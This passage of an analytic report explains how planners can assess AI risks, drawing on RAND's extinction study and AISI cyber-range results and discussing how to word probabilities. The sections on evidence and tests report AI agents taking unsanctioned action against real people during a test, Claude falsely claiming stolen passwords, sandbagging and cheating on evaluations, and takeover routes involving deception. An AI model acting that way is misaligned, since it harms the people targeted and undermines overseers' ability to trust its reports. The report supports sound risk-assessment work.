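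The CIA's manual offers two versions of this. In "what if" analysis, analysts assume that the event has happened and explain how, so that they don't spend the whole meeting on whether it could. In high-impact, low-probability analysis, they start from an event that their colleagues have judged unlikely and explain why it would matter. They then describe one or more paths to it, adding possible triggers such as a leader's death or an economic shock, and list signs that each path has begun. According to a summary of *A Tradecraft Primer*, the benefit is that analysts have to work through scenarios they "might otherwise dismiss".

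Neither technique makes an event more likely, and both work best when the agency has a settled view to challenge. The Sherman Kent Center, part of the CIA's school for analysts, argued that agencies need regular procedures for considering how they might "have gotten it wrong". On AI, an agency may not have a settled view yet, in which case its first task is to write one down.

### RAND's study of extinction

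RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to the worst possible outcome. Michael Vermeer, one of its researchers, described the study for general readers in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. For each of the three routes to extinction it considered, the team asked what AI would have to do to leave nobody alive.

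The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls this wargaming, but nobody played a game. The researchers worked through the physical requirements:

- **Nuclear war.** AI would have to bring about a war that killed everyone, and the team thought that even today's full arsenals would probably fall short, including the effects of fallout and a long winter caused by smoke. People are too numerous and too widely scattered.
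- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would still leave about 800,000 alive. AI would have to find and kill those survivors, or stop them from rebuilding.
- **Geoengineering.** AI would have to arrange the production of enormous quantities of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and keep people from stopping it.

The team also found that any route to extinction would require an AI system to have the aim of causing it, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. The researchers could not rule extinction out but judged it very hard to bring about. In ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer calls for stronger safety measures, not an end to AI research. The Sociable adds that AI could still cause great devastation if people gave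 it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, rejects the approach in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that whoever already controls a population can easily kill it, as past genocides show. An AI system that had taken control would not need to hurry, or to succeed with one weapon in one campaign.

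RAND's team starts with humans in charge and asks how AI could kill them all despite resistance, so the physical obstacles are large. The Observatory starts after humans have lost control, when most of those obstacles have gone. RAND's findings on warheads and diseases could be entirely right without settling the Observatory's point, because the dispute is mainly about whether and how an AI system could gain control. The study is therefore a strong source on the three routes, but analysts will need other sources for the chance of losing control.

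### Exercises played by officials

In an exercise, people have to make the decisions that the writer makes in a written scenario. RAND has long used a format called "The Day After", which it developed in the 1990s for nuclear crises. Players act as senior officials. They receive news of a crisis set some years in the future and must agree on advice to the president before a deadline, and then they receive more news. At the end they return to the present and discuss what the government could do now to make that crisis less likely or easier to handle.

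RAND has run a series of these exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. One of its scenarios, "Two Moonshots", gave its name to a published report. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the main lesson of the 2024 sessions was that players' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

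A planner can learn something about the officials from that result, but little about the technology. A group that pictures AGI as a better office assistant and a group that pictures it as a new kind of weapon will give a president different advice about the same news. It would help to find this out before a real crisis, and a written scenario would probably not have exposed it. But an exercise can't show what China or an AI company would do, since Americans usually play those parts too. The designers also decide what news arrives and when, so players can only respond to dangers the designers thought to include.

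Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND took a different route in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They did not try to say when AGI would arrive. They asked what it could do to national security if it did, and named five problems:

- a sudden breakthrough that gives one country a decisive weapon;
- a slower shift in the balance of power, for example through economic growth;
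- people without expertise becoming able to make weapons of mass destruction;
- artificial entities that act on their own and threaten security;
- instability while countries race to be first.

A list like this lets officials check a policy against several dangers at once. Racing to get the decisive weapon, for instance, is an obvious way to cause the instability. The list also shows gaps in other documents. ODNI's 2026 passage on AI is mostly about the balance of power, with two sentences on human control and nothing on untrained people making weapons. Mitre and Predd do not rank the problems by probability, though, so a government that could work on only two would need another basis for choosing.

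### How a set of scenarios becomes lopsided

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios so that federal, state and local bodies would prepare for the same disasters. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane. Officials then used the scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the resulting list favoured capabilities for dealing with terrorism at the expense of those for other threats.

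Each of the 12 scenarios may have been sensible, but their proportions were biased. If a planner counts how many scenarios call for a particular ability, equipment for detecting chemical weapons will outscore flood pumps simply because officials wrote more scenarios about chemical attacks, even if nobody decided that floods matter less. A set of AI scenarios with ten about hostile states and one about an accident would skew a budget in the same way.

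Mengesha and colleagues doubt that anyone can avoid bias altogether. To limit it, they state their factors in advance and include a scenario for every combination, so that critics can see what they considered and object to what is missing. The method covers only the listed factors, so their own set would still miss a danger outside its four classes. They do not claim that the set is representative.

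An April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues covers the wider habits of people who forecast advanced AI. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers checked it and corrected errors such as invented citations. The review is therefore best read as a guide to the literature, which is how Sarma and colleagues describe it. It deals mostly with forecasts, but several of its criticisms also apply to scenarios.

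The first disagreement is about long chains of events. Supporters of detailed scenarios say that naming each step forces critics to say which one they reject. Sceptics reply that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible scenario. Both are right. Each added step makes the whole scenario less likely, as in the story of the thirty hospitals, so a critic who finds no single step absurd should still doubt the ending.

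Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so they may err in the same direction. An agency that invites twenty experts to a workshop may in effect hear only four or five independent opinions. Published expectations can also change events. An alarming scenario may attract money to the technology it warns about, or persuade a government to develop that technology faster because it fears a rival will.

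They think agencies should choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan, and should not wait for agreement on probabilities. They add that preparing for hard cases often produces tools that help in easier ones. This does not always happen. Britain's influenza plans, for example, served it badly against COVID-19.

### Does vivid detail make a scenario seem likelier?

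Experiments suggest that adding detail to a scenario often makes it seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a conference on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second event cannot be likelier than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

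People can also underestimate the likelihood of events they find hard to picture. In an experiment published in 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an illness spreading on campus and asked some of them to imagine having it. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. An AI-written scam email is easier to picture than a model quietly copying itself between rented computers. Readers may therefore rate the scam too high and the copying too low, even if the analysts describe both fairly.

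Expertise offers limited protection against overestimating the likelihood of detailed scenarios. Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring the predictions of political experts, asked specialists to work through detailed possible futures for countries they knew. The probabilities they assigned rose as they added detail, until those for outcomes that could not all happen added up to well over 100 per cent. The more open-minded experts, normally the better forecasters, inflated their estimates most, apparently because they saw merit in every scenario.

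None of these experiments used intelligence officers or AI scenarios, and the size of the effect depends on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman found that 65 per cent of people made a similar error when they estimated percentages of men with heart attacks, but only 25 per cent of another group did when they estimated how many men out of 100. Asking officials "in how many of 100 futures like this one would the grid fail?" may therefore lead to fewer errors than asking how likely the story seems.

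*AI 2027*, a narrative by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, shows how a story can fix a date in readers' minds. It traces a path from the AI of 2025 to systems that automate AI research. The title still gives 2027, although, according to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 by the end of 2025.

Tetlock's result suggests that analysts can check their estimates by giving the broad outcome a probability first, then dividing it among the detailed stories so that the parts do not exceed the whole. This requires outcomes that are mutually exclusive. The Government Office for Science's five worlds are not, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of them all. A department that wanted probabilities would first have to define separate events within those worlds.

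## Finding evidence, and what stands in for it when there is none

After choosing their scenarios, analysts look for evidence about each one. For many AI scenarios they find very little and write "no data" next to the entry. That phrase can mean at least five different things, each of which supports a different conclusion.

### Five meanings of "no data"

Sometimes the event has never happened. As far as anyone knows, no AI system has blacked out a whole country. The analyst can conclude that such blackouts are not common, but not much more, because capable AI agents are so new. These agents also change often, so the record of earlier versions is limited evidence about later ones.

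Sometimes an event happened and nobody noticed it, or nobody noticed AI's part in it. The NCSC's Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to signs of an attack, notified 8,500 of them of suspected compromises in its latest reporting year, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Some of them presumably hadn't noticed anything wrong. Even a victim who finds the scam email that started an attack usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it. An analyst can therefore treat a count of AI-assisted attacks as a minimum. If the count rises, she should check whether victims have started looking harder.

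Some events cannot be tested safely. Researchers cannot, for example, give novices a chatbot and the ingredients of a dangerous virus to see what they make. They use stand-ins instead, such as a simulated network. Analysts can draw firm conclusions only about the stand-in, and then have to argue that the real case would be similar.

Even simulations can go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. After incidents of this kind, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and said that detecting problems afterwards would not be enough. These accidents are also evidence, because they show that AI agents have acted outside their tests.

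In other cases the answer exists but is secret. An analyst with the right clearance can use it, while a colleague without that clearance may write "no evidence" in good faith. Similarly, the only record of how a criminal used an AI model may be in the private logs of the company that runs it. Outsiders can conclude only that nobody has published the evidence, not that none exists.

Finally, a relevant test may have been run on a model that is now out of date. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) summarised two years of AISI's tests in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Models were succeeding at about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and one had completed an expert-level task for the first time. By spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was passing an average of 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks in AISI's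 advanced suite, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An old result is still useful as a minimum estimate of what AI can do, because newer models seldom do worse on the same task, but it can't show that today's AI is unable to do something.

### What spies and victims can report

Secret reporting is most useful for learning what an adversary intends. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a hostile commander orders his staff to use AI against hospital suppliers. The agency knows what he wants, and perhaps what he believes the tools can do. It doesn't know whether they will work, and the commander may be exaggerating to please his superiors. If the NSA intercepts no such message, there may be no such order, or the agency may be listening to the wrong people.

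Incident records show what victims noticed attackers doing, and they can change quickly. Soon after Richard Horne's warning of November 2026, which went beyond the attacks recorded by then, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That suggests a real change. But the article gives no totals and doesn't explain what counts as "AI-assisted", and victims may have become more likely to blame AI after reading about it in the news.

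The way an agency sorts its records can also hide the effects of AI. According to ITPro's account of the NCSC's annual figures, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. AI can make all four faster and cheaper without adding a new one, so an analyst who looked only at the routes would see almost no effect from AI.

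One incident is enough to show that a kind of attack can happen, but not how common it is. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Google has disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed "zero-day" exploit, which targets a software flaw before its maker has a fix.

### Anthropic's espionage report

One of the most detailed public accounts of an AI-assisted attack came from a company, Anthropic, which published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* in November 2025. Anthropic said it noticed suspicious use of its model Claude in mid-September and investigated for about ten days. It concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government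 agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

No laboratory test could provide this evidence, because a real attacker with real targets chose to leave most of the work to an AI model. But outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that other defenders would need to look for the same group, and some security researchers criticised it for this. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is a share of the work, and it doesn't mean that the group could have done without skilled staff, because people still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

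Anthropic could see the campaign only because the group used Anthropic's own model. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had any logs. Public incident records therefore probably overrepresent attackers who use American commercial models. An analyst who read only these records might conclude that better monitoring by American companies would stop most of the threat.

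### AISI's simulated networks

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do under set conditions. AISI uses two main kinds in cyber security. One is a suite of short, separate tasks, and the other is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack without human help.

Experts built AISI's range "The Last Ones" to resemble a small company's network. It has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The main results since then are below, along with those for two harder ranges: Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy, which simulates a better-protected company.

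| Reported | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| Spring 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
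| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts per model, a difference of one or two successes means little (the next section deals with small samples). But the change from April to December is too large to be luck.

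In April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had got it into the network. The test range had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model could fail repeatedly without the risk a real attacker would face of alerting the victim.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to deal with some of these weaknesses. It built the range with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the simulated company does commercially sensitive research and keeps its research systems separate from its ordinary office network. It has automated protection on its machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

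In the earlier ranges, the designers planted flaws for a model to find, but this time they planted none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models had to find their own way in. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per run and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These costs cover only the computing, and a criminal would also have to pay to get such a model without its safeguards.

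Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off;
- the company had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms;
- AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation;
- the software lacked the security fixes issued from September 2026 onwards;
- a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended.

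The setup error matters most to an analyst. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that breaking into a network is different from starting inside it. The models had no login details, but they began in a position AISI called "assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but poor evidence of whether they could have broken in. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

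Other conditions made the task harder than many real attacks. The simulated company had no forgotten old machines and no real users whose mistakes an attacker could exploit. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

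Haigh's NCSC post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), accompanied AISI's results. Help Net Security reports his view that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security that the NCSC commonly finds. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That advice covers many charts, as well as the NCSC's own May 2025 assessment of AI.

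AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the uplift recorded in each cell of the grid of attacker types described earlier in this report. Zero Energy shows that a model acting alone completed an attack under these conditions, but not whether a criminal gang would gain more than a state agency, which already employs people who can do the same work.

### Errors in the tests themselves

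Test scores can understate a model's abilities. AISI has found that models do better when evaluators let them use more computing power, so a tight limit can lower their scores. Evaluators can also underrate a model if they don't adapt their set-up to it. A model might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and AISI has run exercises to test how well evaluators can detect this.

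Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer has solved a different problem from the one the chart is meant to show, although finding shortcuts is also useful to an attacker. Evaluators therefore need to read what the model did as well as its score.

DSIT and the NCSC wrote in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of the real world. Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing results from different evaluators. Irregular, a security company with its own tests, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not successfully attack any fully hardened ones.

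This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". The security of AISI's network had been reviewed, but the network had no defenders. Irregular also scored GPT-6 Astra at 52 per cent on evading detection, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the newer model improved much more on Irregular's other tasks. If evasion is lagging, the security team that AISI left out could make a large difference, and Haigh was right to single it out.

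### A wet-lab trial with 153 novices

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly split people into two groups, give only one group the AI, and compare how they do. The random split makes the groups alike in most other ways, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports such a trial. From June to August 2025, the researchers had 153 novices try laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking measure afterwards.

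Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the core tasks. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

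An official worried about terrorists could take some comfort from this. DSIT reported in its December 2025 summary that AI systems were outperforming PhD researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. But the trial suggests that good advice does not quickly make up for a lack of laboratory experience, since someone can read an excellent explanation of how to keep cells alive and still kill them.

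But the trial supports only a narrow conclusion. Only nine people finished in total, so the researchers could have missed a fairly large effect on the full sequence. They tested novices over one summer, and a trained biologist who needed help with a single step might gain more, or less. The models also dated from mid-2025. An analyst writing in December 2026 can say that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virus builders within a few months, but she has no trial of this kind to cite for the AI of December 2026.

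Trials will probably always lag behind new models. Recruiting people, running the experiment and analysing it took the researchers most of a year, and companies released several generations of models in the meantime. A computer-run evaluation can test a new model within days but leaves out the human user. Analysts usually need both, and they need to say how old each result is.

### Expert opinion and historical analogy

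When nobody can run a test, agencies often ask experts. A survey measures what experts believe, which is useful if they know something the agency doesn't and are not all repeating one another.

Even people who work directly on a question can be badly wrong about timing. AISI spent five months building a test range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian, according to Engadget. This error is one reason to doubt confident predictions that AI will not do something soon, and to ask experts for a range of dates.

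Analysts who use a historical analogy assume that a new case will go the way a past one did, so the result depends heavily on the case they pick. In April 2017 hackers leaked a tool widely attributed to the NSA, and within a month the WannaCry ransomware was using it to lock computers around the world, including in many British hospitals. Analysts who pick this case would expect criminals to get hold of the best AI for hacking quickly.

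Military history suggests a slower pace. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI and turn it into an advantage in battle. By that analogy, a new model would make little difference to a war fought next year.

Both analogies may hold, for different users. The criminals could use the leaked tool immediately and without anyone's approval, while an army must train soldiers, buy secure computers and fit AI into older systems. An analyst can ask which case her scenario resembles. An AI that a lone gang can rent is like the leaked tool, and one that must guide missiles is like the army's equipment. She should also look for differences that make the comparison fail. For example, in 2017 Microsoft had already issued a fix for the flaw, so hospitals could have protected themselves by updating their machines.

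### From capability to use

Mathur reports that AISI lists several obstacles between a test result and a successful attack. Companies monitor their models and block some requests. An attacker has to get into the network, then avoid or outpace anyone watching it. The attacker also has to want to attack that particular target, and AISI's tests don't measure intent.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model can take over a certain type of hospital network in 90 per cent of tests. A gang has a 20 per cent chance of getting the model to cooperate, a 50 per cent chance of getting into the network and a 40 per cent chance of avoiding the security team. The chance that all four steps succeed is 3.6 per cent. If a better model raises the 90 per cent to 100, the gang's chance rises only to 4 per cent. If somebody releases a similar model for free download with no safeguards,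 the 20 per cent might become 100, which would raise the gang's chance to 18 per cent.

In this example the release of the files matters far more than the higher test score. It also shows why the lag between open-weight and closed models is important evidence. In 2026 AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed much like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

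The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a full-length attempt at an AISI cyber range cost about $85 with an older Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a cheap model can make many more attempts for the same money, though each one may still alert the victim.

Haigh inferred from a lag of 4 to 6 months that open models with cyber abilities like those of GPT-6 Astra would likely appear during 2027. The projection is reasonable, but it assumes companies will keep making their best models free to download. Their government could stop them, or they might decide the models are worth more if kept private.

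### Chinese models that outsiders can't test

Chinese open-weight releases also matter because Western evaluators can examine them freely, which they cannot do with models that Chinese companies keep private. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

Carlos Perez, director of security intelligence at the American company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have "limited visibility" into the models China does not release. The true gap may therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. It could easily be smaller, because a company can always use its own open model and may have a better one it has not released. AISI also thinks its tests may slightly underestimate open models, because it did not tune its methods for them.

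The gap could also be larger. Good scores on Western tests may overstate the ability of a model trained on the outputs of American systems, a practice that American agencies complained about in September 2026. Such a model might do less well on unfamiliar work.

An intelligence agency can try to fill this gap with secret reporting, for example by recruiting someone at a Chinese laboratory who might reveal a model's existence, size or test scores. The scores would come from the laboratory's own tests, so analysts would have to work out what those tests measure. They could also look at indirect signs, such as how many advanced chips the laboratory has.

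Public test scores may also be the wrong evidence to rely on. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better data. If he is right, an analyst could measure the gap to the month and still not know who was ahead in practice. Evidence about exercises, purchases and training in the Chinese armed forces might be more useful.

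### A test on classified networks, retold

In June 2026 an unpublished American test became public through a senator's remark, and its meaning changed as people repeated it. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him this.

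Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* describes how the remark spread after the Economist repeated it. Some social media posts claimed that the NSA had confirmed the break-ins. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that the NSA had made no statement and that the model had been taking part in an authorised exercise on government networks.

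Later that month a US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which appeared in AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The accounts differ in ways that would matter on a threat chart:

| Account | What the model did within hours | Which systems |
|---|---|---|
| Warner, citing Rudd | "Broke into" them | "Almost all of our classified systems" |
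| Security Affairs headline | Broke into them | Almost all NSA classified systems |
| Unnamed official, to AP | Identified certain vulnerabilities, which it did not necessarily exploit in that time | Highly sensitive and secure government systems |

The Security Affairs headline *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* narrows "our" systems, which could mean the whole government's, to the NSA's. The article also places Warner's remark in the Senate Intelligence Committee, whereas AP places it in the Banking Committee.

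The most important difference is between finding a flaw and using it, because a well-run classified network may have other defences between the flaw and the secrets. The official said only that finding flaws within hours doesn't mean exploiting them within hours, which leaves open whether the model broke in. Warner and the official could both be accurate if the model got in some time later, or if Rudd used "broke into" loosely.

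The official's version is more precise, but the official was anonymous, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The official and Warner may both have been truthful, but neither was a neutral observer. The government was in a dispute with Anthropic over the same models and had just ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Warner was arguing for faster testing of AI models before release, and a dramatic result helped his case.

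On the day of AP's report, The New York Times said the NSA had lost access to Mythos during the dispute, according to Reuters' *Anthropics Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems AP reports*. If so, the NSA could not easily have repeated the test to settle the matter.

It is also unclear how much the result depends on this particular model. AP reports that more than 100 cyber security experts and company leaders wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, an analyst should read the test as evidence about several leading models and about the networks themselves. As The Next Web (2026) points out, few people dispute the capability, and the argument is over how to interpret the test.

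An analyst outside the agencies could record one unnamed official's claim that an AI model, in an authorised test, found flaws in highly sensitive American systems within hours, and a senator's second-hand account of a much wider success. Somebody in Washington knows how many systems the model entered, if any, but has not published the number.

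## Rating likelihood, confidence and impact

After collecting the evidence, analysts have to say how likely each scenario is and how bad it would be. Most of them give likelihood in words, which readers can interpret very differently. In 1951 the CIA's estimators wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials behind the sentence, meant odds of about 65:35 in favour of an attack, but he learned that a State Department official had taken it to mean something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

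### The two official scales

The American and British governments now both require analysts to choose likelihood terms from a fixed list. American agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI has since amended the directive but kept the scale. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, whose current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

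| US terms (either set) | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
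| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American bands have no gaps between them, but the British ones do, so an analyst using the British bands who thinks an event has a 22 per cent chance has to round her estimate up or down.

The two scales differ most just below an even chance. An American analyst calls an event with a 42 per cent chance "unlikely", while a British analyst calls it a "realistic possibility". The American phrase draws attention to the event not happening, and the British phrase to it happening. In the 1990s the Norwegian psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that this difference in wording can change decisions. They told some people that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of helping and others that it was "quite uncertain"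 to help. Both groups gave the treatment about the same chance of success, but far more people in the "some possibility" group recommended it.

Neither scale suits very rare events. A British analyst would write "remote chance" for an event with a 4 per cent chance and for one with a 0.004 per cent chance, though the first is a thousand times more likely. The American scale does not go below 1 per cent. Many of the worst AI scenarios fall in this low range, where the official terms are least informative for ministers.

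Analysts may use the scales less than the rules suggest. A commentator in The Cipher Brief who has sat through debates about "likely" and "very likely" calls the American scale "restrictive and cumbersome". He thinks analysts seldom consult it, partly because their best work is often a quick email or phone call.

### What readers take the words to mean

In the 1970s researchers gave 23 NATO officers sentences that differed only in the likelihood phrase, and asked what percentage each phrase meant. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the others, even though they were used to reading intelligence reports.

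David Budescu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2009, using sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Readers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Giving them the panel's table of definitions did not solve the problem. Their answers also varied with their opinions about climate change. The same could happen with reports on AI, since many readers already have strong views on it.

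Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American scale online in 2019 with 924 people. Some participants saw the official range in brackets inside the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could open a table of definitions in a new window or hover over the word to see its range, and a control group got no numbers. When the range was in the sentence, people's answers matched the official meaning 66 per cent of the time on average, against 32 per cent for the control group. The table and the hover text made little difference, probably because few people looked at them.

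Printing numbers therefore helps if readers can't avoid seeing them, though about a third of the answers were still wrong. The participants were members of the public, and a minister who receives such reports every week may do better, but the NATO officers' answers suggest that experience alone is not enough.

The UK government says it prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and it worries that a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested a version of this worry on national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made the overconfident ones even more overconfident.

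Expressing likelihood in words also reduces accuracy. In another study, Friedman and colleagues rounded hundreds of thousands of numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the seven American bands. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. An agency can avoid some of this loss by printing a narrower range beside the official word when its analysts can justify one.

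### Why analysts state confidence separately

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and analytic confidence is how strong the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. An analyst might also give a 50 per cent chance that a Chinese laboratory is hiding a model better than any American one, because she has almost no information. More study of the coin would not change the first estimate, but one good source in the laboratory could move the second to 10 or 90 per cent, so a minister might want to pay for better information before acting on that estimate.

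Readers sometimes take low confidence to mean low likelihood. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, warns against this. An improbable event will probably not happen, but low confidence in one outcome does not imply high confidence in the opposite one. Low confidence means that the current understanding could easily change.

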